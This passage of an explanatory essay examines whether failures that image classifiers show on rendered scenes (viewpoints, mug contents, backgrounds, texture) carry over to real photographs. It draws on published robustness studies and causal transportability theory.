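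The study has no matching photographs, so we don't know whether these failures would also occur in real images. Very pale and very dark skin recurred among the failing faces, along with long noses, tucked-in jaws and lopsided features. The skin colour pattern could come from a serious bias in the network or from a face model that renders such skin badly, and we can't tell which by searching further in the same simulator.

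Even when renders and photographs agree in most scenes, the failures that a search finds may not recur in photographs. Ruiz and colleagues state that their method needs the network's error on the render to be close to its error on the matching real image in most scenes. Suppose renders and photographs agree in 99% of random scenes, which meets this condition, and the model fails on 1% of renders. Every one of those failures could be among the 1% of scenes that disagree. A search for failures would then return only rendering errors.

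### From a failing point to a failing region

A failure at one exact combination of settings may depend on a detail that no real scene would reproduce. Ruiz and colleagues therefore suggest checking whether the failure extends to its surroundings. Their method works like the fill tool in a drawing program:

1. Start from a failing combination of settings and lay a grid around it.
2. Test its neighbours, which differ by one step in one setting. With two settings there are 4 neighbours, and with 62 there are 124.
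3. Keep the neighbours that also fail, and test their neighbours in turn.
4. Stop when every point next to the region passes.

The test used one setting for head shape and one for skin texture. Of the four networks examined, only one had a failing region in that range. All four were trained on the same photographs, so the region depended on the network's design or training method.

A failing region is better evidence than a single failing point because it is less likely to be a fluke. It is also easier for an auditor to test with a real camera, which nobody can place at exactly 37.2 degrees. But neighbouring renders share the same mesh, materials and renderer. If the software draws dark skin badly, a whole region of dark-skinned faces may fail, and the fill method will map that region just as it would a real weakness.

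Leclerc and colleagues checked two findings about which parts of a mug are visible against photographs of other mugs. On renders, their classifier did worse when the side opposite the handle was visible, and better when the bottom rim was. In ImageNet's validation photographs, it also did poorly on mugs whose handle was hidden, and did worse when the camera was higher up, where the bottom rim is harder to see. These comparisons are rough because they use only 50 photographs of mugs. But unlike the studio test, photographs of many different mugs can show that a finding isn't peculiar to one mesh, and nobody has to rebuild a scene.

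### Failures that several models share

For each object, Alcorn and colleagues took 1,350 poses that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with high confidence and showed the renders to two other classifiers. AlexNet mislabelled a median of 99.9% of them and ResNet-50 a median of 99.4%. These shared errors are suggestive but not conclusive evidence that the poses themselves are hard.

These figures are weak evidence of shared weaknesses, because the classifiers mislabelled almost every render. AlexNet mislabelled a median of 99.67% of renders of the same objects in random poses, so knowing that Inception-v3 had failed on a render barely helped to predict whether AlexNet would. Some of the failures occurred because the objects were upside down or very far away. The classifiers also usually gave different wrong labels. Only 10.1% of AlexNet's and 27.7% of ResNet-50's matched Inception-v3's.

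A comparison with the object detector YOLOv3 is more informative, because it has a proper baseline. On 13 objects that YOLOv3 was trained to detect, it was right in 81% of the poses that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly with high confidence, but in only 24.5% of those that Inception-v3 had mislabelled. The two systems therefore tend to fail on the same renders, although they were trained for different tasks on different photographs. The effect varied a great deal between objects. Of the 1,350 poses per object that Inception-v3 had mislabelled, YOLOv3 recognised the school bus in 4 and the jeans in 943.

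Even if models strongly tend to share failures, those failures may not recur in photographs, because a flaw in the render can fool every model. Alcorn and colleagues also filmed a phone, a pair of jeans, a street sign and an umbrella, and found that Inception-v3 mislabelled some frames shot from odd angles. Odd angles can therefore fool it in real images, but these angles had not been identified beforehand from the renders.

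Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, designed a search to make failures more likely to survive outside the renderer. They represent an object with a neural radiance field, a network that learns an object's appearance from many pictures and can then draw it from new angles. Their program looks for a whole range of camera positions that fool the classifier, by maximising:

average error over the range + λ × spread of the range

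The number λ sets how much the spread counts. Without the spread term, the best range would shrink to the single worst viewpoint, because an average can't be higher than the highest value in it. Dong and colleagues argue that a small flaw in the neural copy might fool a classifier from one viewpoint but is unlikely to do so consistently from many. A range also allows for a camera that is slightly out of place.

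They tested the idea on 100 objects that existed only as ordinary 3D models. They trained a neural copy of each one, searched for a bad viewpoint on the copy, and then looked at the original model from the same viewpoint. These are the percentages of objects for which the classifier was wrong on the copy and on the original:

| Classifier and permitted camera changes | Search without spread: copy → original | Search with spread: copy → original |
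|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, shifting | 60 → 44 | 67 → 46 |
| ResNet-50, turning | 94 → 84 | 96 → 92 |
| ResNet-50, both | 96 → 87 | 98 → 91 |
| ViT-B/16, shifting | 55 → 31 | 59 → 32 |
| ViT-B/16, turning | 87 → 78 | 91 → 85 |
| ViT-B/16, both | 91 → 77 | 92 → 88 |

The failure rate is lower on the original than on the copy in every row, as one would expect if the search had partly exploited flaws in the copy. Searching for a range narrowed this gap when the camera could turn, for example from 14 points to 4 for the classifier ViT-B/16 with both kinds of change. It didn't help when the camera could only shift, and the gap there was 21 to 27 points. The copy and the original showed the same object and neither involved a photograph, so the gap between a render and a real object could well be larger.

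Dong and colleagues also ran the method on real objects. They report that their experiments confirm the expected benefits of using a range of viewpoints, including more consistent failures when the camera moves slightly, and that the bad viewpoints often fooled other classifiers too. They collected such viewpoints in a test set called ImageNet-V, on which 40 classifiers did much worse than usual. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) argues that this kind of search is needed because photograph collections with unusual viewpoints, such as ObjectNet, can't measure performance at the worst viewpoint. It also criticises ViewFool for finding too narrow a variety of bad viewpoints. In *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), Ruan, Dong and colleagues let the search cover several separate ranges at once, and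 made classifiers more robust by training them on the viewpoints it found.

After such training, a retest on the same meshes can overstate how much the network has improved. When Alcorn and colleagues trained AlexNet on failing poses of their 30 objects, its median error on those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven other objects from the same classes, it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. A developer who repeated only the original rendered test would have thought the problem nearly solved, although the network still failed on most poses of a bus or car that was not used in the training.

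## What sensitivity on renders shows about the cues a model uses

A model can fail on a render and on the matching photograph for different reasons, so even perfect agreement between the failures would not show which cues the model uses. Rendered tests record only how the model's output responds to changes in renders. Inferring how the model handles photographs from those responses requires several further assumptions.

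### Sensitivity, reliance and harm

A model is sensitive to a factor if its output changes when the factor changes. It relies on a cue if its output depends on that cue in the photographs it will be used on. The reliance is harmful if it causes errors on those photographs.

An auditor might take 1,000 photographs of mugs in the place where a classifier will be used, then retake each one with the mug emptied. If the classifier is right only with the original contents in 35 cases and right only with the mug empty in 10, it relies on the contents in at least 45 photographs. This reliance causes 10 errors but prevents 35, so a classifier that treated every mug as empty would get 25 fewer right.

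Whether such a dependence is a fault is partly a matter of judgement. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) studied tests that change part of an input, and called a model counterfactually invariant to a property if changing that property never changes the prediction. The analyst still has to decide which properties should not matter. Coffee is reasonable evidence of a mug for software that sorts holiday photographs, but not for a dishwashing robot that mostly handles empty mugs.

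### The liquid in the mug

Leclerc and colleagues mapped their classifier's accuracy onto the surface of a rendered mug and found lower accuracy when the inside was visible. They suspected that the classifier had learned to use the contents as context, because mugs in ImageNet usually contain coffee. To test this, they filled the mug with mixtures of water, milk and coffee, using only camera positions that showed the inside. The test covered one mug, one virtual studio and one classifier.

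The classifier gave the same label for every liquid in only 20.7% of viewpoints. It was most likely to predict "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee. As water or milk replaced the coffee, its predictions shifted towards "bucket", "cup" and "pill bottle". The researchers took this as support for their hypothesis that the classifier relies partly on a mug's contents.

The 20.7% is hard to interpret. A viewpoint counts as constant only if no mixture changes the label, so testing more mixtures tends to lower the figure. If each of 30 mixtures had an independent 5% chance of changing the label, only 21% of viewpoints would stay constant. The figure also counts switches between two wrong labels, such as "bucket" and "cup", which may be common because the classifier rarely recognised the rendered mug even on plain white. The shift towards "coffee mug" when the mug holds coffee is better evidence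 of the cues the classifier uses, since unstable answers alone would not favour coffee.

To conclude from these renders that the classifier uses a mug's contents in photographs, one has to assume that only the liquid changed, that the classifier treats rendered and photographed coffee alike, and that it weighs the contents against other cues the same way in both kinds of image.

The software kept the mug, the camera and the studio the same, but replacing milk with black coffee also changes the brightness of the middle of the image and how sharply the rim stands out. The classifier may be responding to a dark disc inside a pale ring, whatever the disc is made of. Coffee does look like this in a photograph, so the distinction doesn't matter to an auditor who only wants to know whether mugs of milk are at risk. It does matter for a claim about coffee, because an empty mug with a dark glaze inside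 might get the same benefit. Rendering such a mug would test this without any photographs.

The rendered coffee may also affect the classifier differently from real coffee, which has bubbles, reflections and a stain where the level has dropped. Smooth rendered milk might resemble a plastic lid, which could explain some of the "pill bottle" answers. The best evidence against this concern is the 85% agreement in the rebuilt studio scenes, where the mug was among the more reliable objects. But those scenes varied the object's position and orientation, not its contents, so they are little evidence about liquids. Photographing a real mug with a fixed camera, first with coffee in it and then with milk, would provide much better evidence.

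Even if the classifier responds to rendered coffee exactly as it does to real coffee, the coffee may matter more in renders because the other cues are weaker there. A classifier gives each label a score and picks the highest. In this invented example, the "lead" is the score for "coffee mug" minus the score for its closest rival:

| | Photograph | Render |
|---|---|---|
| Lead from everything except the liquid | +3.0 | +0.5 |
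| Lead with coffee, which adds 1 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| Lead with milk, which subtracts 1 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Does milk change the label? | No | Yes |

The liquid has the same effect on the score in both columns, but it changes the label only on the render. This may well have happened in the actual experiment, because a classifier that rarely recognises a mug probably has only a small lead even when it gets the mug right. A tester can partly address the objection by logging scores as well as labels, and by using renders on which the classifier's lead is about as large as on typical photographs. This approach still assumes that the liquid's effect on the score does not depend on the other cues, which may be false for a deep network.

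### One background result and several explanations

Leclerc and colleagues also placed the mug in all 408 of their panoramic backgrounds. The classifier did best against backgrounds tagged as skies, fields and mountains, and worst against those tagged as indoor, city or building. If it simply relied on familiar surroundings to recognise mugs, it should have done best indoors.

The researchers attribute the errors to background clutter. They measured each background's complexity by averaging the output of an edge detector, and found that the classifier mislabelled the mug more often against complex backgrounds. The backgrounds with the highest accuracy also tended to look uncluttered.

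Clutter could explain the result, but so could lighting, because each panorama also lights the mug and an open sky changes that light along with the scenery. Some backgrounds may also have led the classifier towards a specific wrong answer. Its second most common answer was "birdhouse" at a pond and "traffic light" on a pavement, although neither scene contained that object. This does look like reliance on context, but the context favours an object other than a mug.

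The result also doesn't rule out that kitchens help the classifier. If a kitchen raised accuracy by 5 points through association and lowered it by 20 through clutter, the log would show only the net loss of 15 points. The software also placed the mug in random poses and positions, so the mug presumably often seemed to float. A kitchen may not give the classifier the same context for a floating mug as for one standing on a worktop.

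Further renders could help to separate these explanations:

| Possible cause of low accuracy indoors | Renders to compare |
|---|---|
| Clutter distracts the classifier | The same room before and after clearing it, with the same light on the mug |
| The background favours another object | Two equally complex scenes, one typical of mugs and one typical of something else |
| The light is worse indoors | The same indoor scene, with the mug lit first by the room and then by an open sky |

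Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, faced a similar problem with edited photographs. They cut objects such as dogs, birds and vehicles out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. Cutting and pasting leaves marks that could themselves cause errors, so they compared two edited versions, one with a background from another photograph of the same class and one with a background from a random class.

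A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet was 96.2% accurate on the original photographs, 82.3% with same-class backgrounds and 76.3% with random ones. Changing the background's class accounts for only 6 of the roughly 20 points lost between the originals and the random backgrounds, so comparing only those two would overstate the effect of misleading backgrounds. Across the five ImageNet models in the study, the gap between same-class and random backgrounds ranged from 6 to 14 points.

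Xiao and colleagues also trained classifiers on a smaller set of images in nine broad classes. These classifiers needed the background to classify about 35% of the test images correctly, while the background caused errors on only a few. So reliance on backgrounds was common and usually helpful on photographs like those used in training. It could still cause errors elsewhere, since for 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the classifier predict the background's class.

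### Texture on renders and in photographs

Changing the texture had a much larger effect on renders. Leclerc and colleagues took objects such as a mug, a teapot and a hammer, and replaced their surfaces with seven animal skins, including zebra, crocodile and elephant. On renders that the classifier had labelled correctly before the change, accuracy fell by 90 to 95%, whichever skin they used. The new labels usually matched the skin better than the shape. One exception was the pitcher, which the classifier most often called a vase.

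The loss of accuracy alone would be weak evidence that the classifier uses texture, because a new skin also changes an object's colour and makes it look unlike anything in the training photographs. The classifier's answers also tended to match the skin, which is stronger evidence. But this only shows which cue has more influence when shape and texture conflict. An ordinary teapot has both the shape and the surface of a teapot, so a model that labels a striped teapot "zebra" might still recognise an ordinary one mainly by its shape.

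Researchers still disagree about how much image classifiers rely on texture. The best-known claim comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They first tested convolutional networks (CNNs) on silhouettes and line drawings, and the networks did much worse than people. But the researchers recognised that networks cope badly with any images very different from their training photographs, which is also the main worry about renders. They therefore used style transfer, which gives one image the texture of another, to make 1,280 images, such as a cat with elephant skin.

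Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while ResNet-50 chose the texture 77.9% of the time. Leclerc and colleagues designed their animal-skin test to look for the same bias toward texture in more realistic images, and concluded that it was present.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the hybrid images favour texture. Style transfer covers the background as well as the object, so the texture fills more of the image than the shape does. The borrowed textures also carry colour and pieces of outline. Instead of making cues compete, the researchers weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs and measured how much of its original accuracy a standard ResNet-50 kept:

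| Change to the photograph | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Smoothing away fine texture | 80% |
| Shuffling the pieces of a 3 × 3 grid, which disrupts the overall shape | 83% |
| Shuffling the pieces of a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up parts of the object | 28% |

They conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the outline of a handle, rather than texture. The architecture does not fix this reliance, since a ResNet-50 trained with newer methods kept 62% of its accuracy under the 6 × 6 shuffle. They also acknowledge that smoothing leaves some texture and that shuffling adds artificial edges between the pieces.

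*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) objects to how the original test is scored. A model that identifies the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same shape preference as one that identifies them in 80% and 20%. When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks choose from all of ImageNet's labels, the networks identified the shape in an average of 4% of the hybrid images, the texture in 21%, and neither in most of them.

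In the latest reply, *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) defend the original view. They point out that shuffling might destroy more information about the object than smoothing does. To allow for this, they used hand-designed image measurements to estimate how much each distortion reduces the differences between classes. They then compared blur, which removes texture, with warping, which disrupts shape, at similar estimated losses. All five convolutional networks lost more accuracy under blur than under warping, so they conclude that these networks rely more on texture.

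But blur damages shape too. Burgert and colleagues measured how much shape remains after filtering, on a scale where the original photograph scores 1. The kind of blur used in the newer study scored 0.66, while a filter that better preserves edges scored 0.80. Some of the loss that Jiang and colleagues attribute to texture could therefore come from softened outlines, and the dispute remains open.

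Whichever side is right, the 90 to 95% loss on renders doesn't measure how much the classifier relies on texture in ordinary photographs. A plain grey surface would be a better test than zebra skin, because it removes the texture without adding a conflicting one. The tester could also distort the teapot's shape while keeping its surface. Spray-painting a real teapot grey and photographing it before and after would show whether the classifier responds to the loss of texture the same way in real photographs.

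### Two models that renders cannot tell apart

Suppose two classifiers, G and H, give the same answer on every render of a mug, and both do better when the mug holds coffee than when it holds milk. G also uses the contents as a cue in photographs. H recognises photographed mugs by fine detail in the glaze and uses the contents only when that detail is missing, as it is in all the renders.

| Accuracy | Render, coffee | Render, milk | Photograph, coffee | Photograph, milk |
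|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 60% | 30% | 85% | 55% |
| H | 60% | 30% | 85% | 85% |

To tell classifiers G and H apart, the auditor has to photograph the same mugs with coffee and then with milk, keeping everything else fixed. With milk, G's accuracy falls by 30 points and H's stays the same. Any number of additional renders from the same software would not separate them, nor would photographs of only mugs of coffee, because both classifiers score 85% on those photographs.

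Ordinary photographs, without matched pairs, are a weaker substitute. Veitch and colleagues show that in problems where the true label influences the input (as the presence of a mug influences a photograph), an invariant model's predictions should be unrelated to the irrelevant property among inputs with the same label. If H is invariant to a mug's contents, it should do about equally well on photographs of mugs with coffee and mugs with milk. But this check assumes that nothing else varies with the contents. If people tend to photograph coffee from above and milk from the side, H could do better on one group because of the camera angle.

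An auditor who has only renders can still look for a warning sign by rendering the glaze in more detail. If the effect of the coffee shrinks as the detail increases, the classifier may be like H. If the effect stays the same, the classifier may be like G, or the renderer may still lack the particular detail that H uses.

### When a causal effect carries over

In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) developed a general theory of when a causal effect measured in one setting also holds in another, which they call transportability. In one of their examples, researchers test a treatment in Los Angeles and want to know its effect in New York, where people are older. The researchers draw a diagram of what causes what and mark every process that may differ between the cities.

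The effect carries over unchanged if, once the experimenter has set the treatment, none of the marked differences can influence the outcome. If Los Angeles and New York differ only in the ages of their residents, and the treatment works equally well for people of the same age in both cities, researchers can still work out the effect for New York. They weight the effect measured in each age group in Los Angeles by that group's share of New York's population.

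For the mug, the diagram is a short chain:

liquid in the mug → image → model's answer

The step from image to answer is the same in both settings, because the model's parameters are fixed. The step from liquid to image differs, because software produces the image in one setting and a camera produces it in the other. This difference can influence the answer, so the theory gives no general licence to carry the effect over unchanged. (It would not matter if real mugs simply held coffee more often than rendered ones. That changes how many photographs the effect applies to, but not what coffee does in a given scene.)

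Pearl and Bareinboim analyse a similar case in medicine, where a drug acts partly through something measurable, such as cholesterol, and cholesterol responds differently to the drug in the new population. Their solution combines the trial's results at each cholesterol level with data from the new population on how the drug changes cholesterol. Applying the same idea to the mug gives:

chance of an answer with real coffee = sum over all images of (chance of the answer given the image × chance that photographing real coffee produces the image)

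The auditor can find the first quantity by running the model. The second requires photographs of real coffee, or a good reason to believe that the renderer reproduces their relevant features. The renders and photographs may differ in any way that doesn't affect the model's response to the coffee. But for the effect to transfer, real coffee has to change the features the model uses in the same way as rendered coffee does, and the rest of the image must not change how much those features affect the model's output. With H, the effect would fail to transfer even if the coffee were rendered perfectly, because the glaze is wrong.

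The theory also explains why G and H are a problem for any simulation-only audit. Proving that an effect is not transportable requires two causal models that fit all the available data but disagree about the effect in the new setting. For an auditor who has only renders, G and H lead to such a pair.

### Why a null result is weaker than a positive one

A renderer can vary only the cues that its makers or users put in. If the rendered coffee has no steam or foam, the test can't show whether the classifier uses them. So even if the classifier had given the same label for every liquid, that wouldn't have shown that it ignores a mug's contents.

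The designers of a rendered test often wouldn't think to include the relevant cue. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) examined what a network had learned from ImageNet and found 322 unwanted cues, spread over 233 of the 1,000 classes. One was the bird feeder, which was visible in about 15% of the training photographs of hummingbirds. They then collected real photographs that showed a feeder but no hummingbird, and four classifiers labelled some of them "hummingbird", even when there were bees on the feeder. Testing a rendered hummingbird against forests and skies would not have revealed this.

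A test can also find no effect even though the model uses the cue. A classifier that almost never recognises a rendered bowl can't lose much accuracy when the tester changes the bowl's contents, and one that recognises every baseball by a wide margin may still label them correctly whatever the background. Averages can hide an effect too, if a cue helps from some viewpoints and hurts from others.

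Renderers can also add false cues. An unnaturally clean outline might be enough for the classifier to recognise every rendered mug, so the liquid would make no difference. The same classifier might need the liquid to recognise mugs in photographs with softer outlines.

False cues weaken positive results as well, since a classifier may react to rendered milk only because it looks like plastic. But a positive result still shows that the classifier responds to something the tester changed, and it gives the auditor something specific to photograph. After a null result, anything the renderer left out might still matter.

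How much weaker a null result is than a positive one depends on how often the test misses cues the model relies on and how often it responds to cues the model doesn't rely on. Suppose a model relies on half of the cues an auditor tests, and the rendered test gives a positive result for 60% of those cues and 20% of the others. A positive result is then right 75% of the time and a null result 67% of the time. If the figures were 80% and 40%, the null result would be more reliable. Missed cues are probably the bigger problem in simple scenes, which contain few of the things a model could have learned to use.

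A null result is more convincing if the same rendered test detects reliance on the cue in a second model known to have it, such as one trained on photographs in which every mug contains coffee and no other container does. The face recognition networks with a planted yaw weakness provided this kind of check for head pose. The check still wouldn't rule out a model that works like H in reverse, using the contents only when the glaze looks real.

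### Claims about cues, from weakest to strongest

Each claim below goes further than the one before it and needs additional evidence:

1. **The output changes with this factor in these renders.** The evidence is a log of renders in which the tester changed only that factor. It should include scores as well as labels, and a harmless change for comparison, such as moving the camera very slightly.

2. **This cue causes the change in these renders.** The tester also needs renders that separate the cue from whatever changed with it, such as an empty mug with a dark interior to separate coffee from darkness.

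3. **The model responds to this cue in renders generally.** The effect has to recur with other mugs, scenes and lighting, and preferably in a second renderer with different flaws.

4. **The output changes with this cue in photographs.** This takes matched photographs, such as the same mug with real coffee and then real milk, taken from a fixed camera. Repeat photographs with nothing changed show how much the output varies anyway.

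5. **The model relies on this cue in the photographs it will meet.** The auditor needs a random sample of those photographs and a way to change the cue in each, by restaging the scene or editing the image. Edited images need a control for the editing, like the same-class backgrounds that Xiao and colleagues used. The result is the share of photographs in which the output changes.

6. **This cue causes errors in use.** The auditor also needs the correct labels, to count how many wrong answers become right when the cue is removed or made neutral, and how many right answers become wrong. The photographs of feeders without hummingbirds prove that a cue can cause errors, but the number of errors in use depends on how often the model meets such a feeder.
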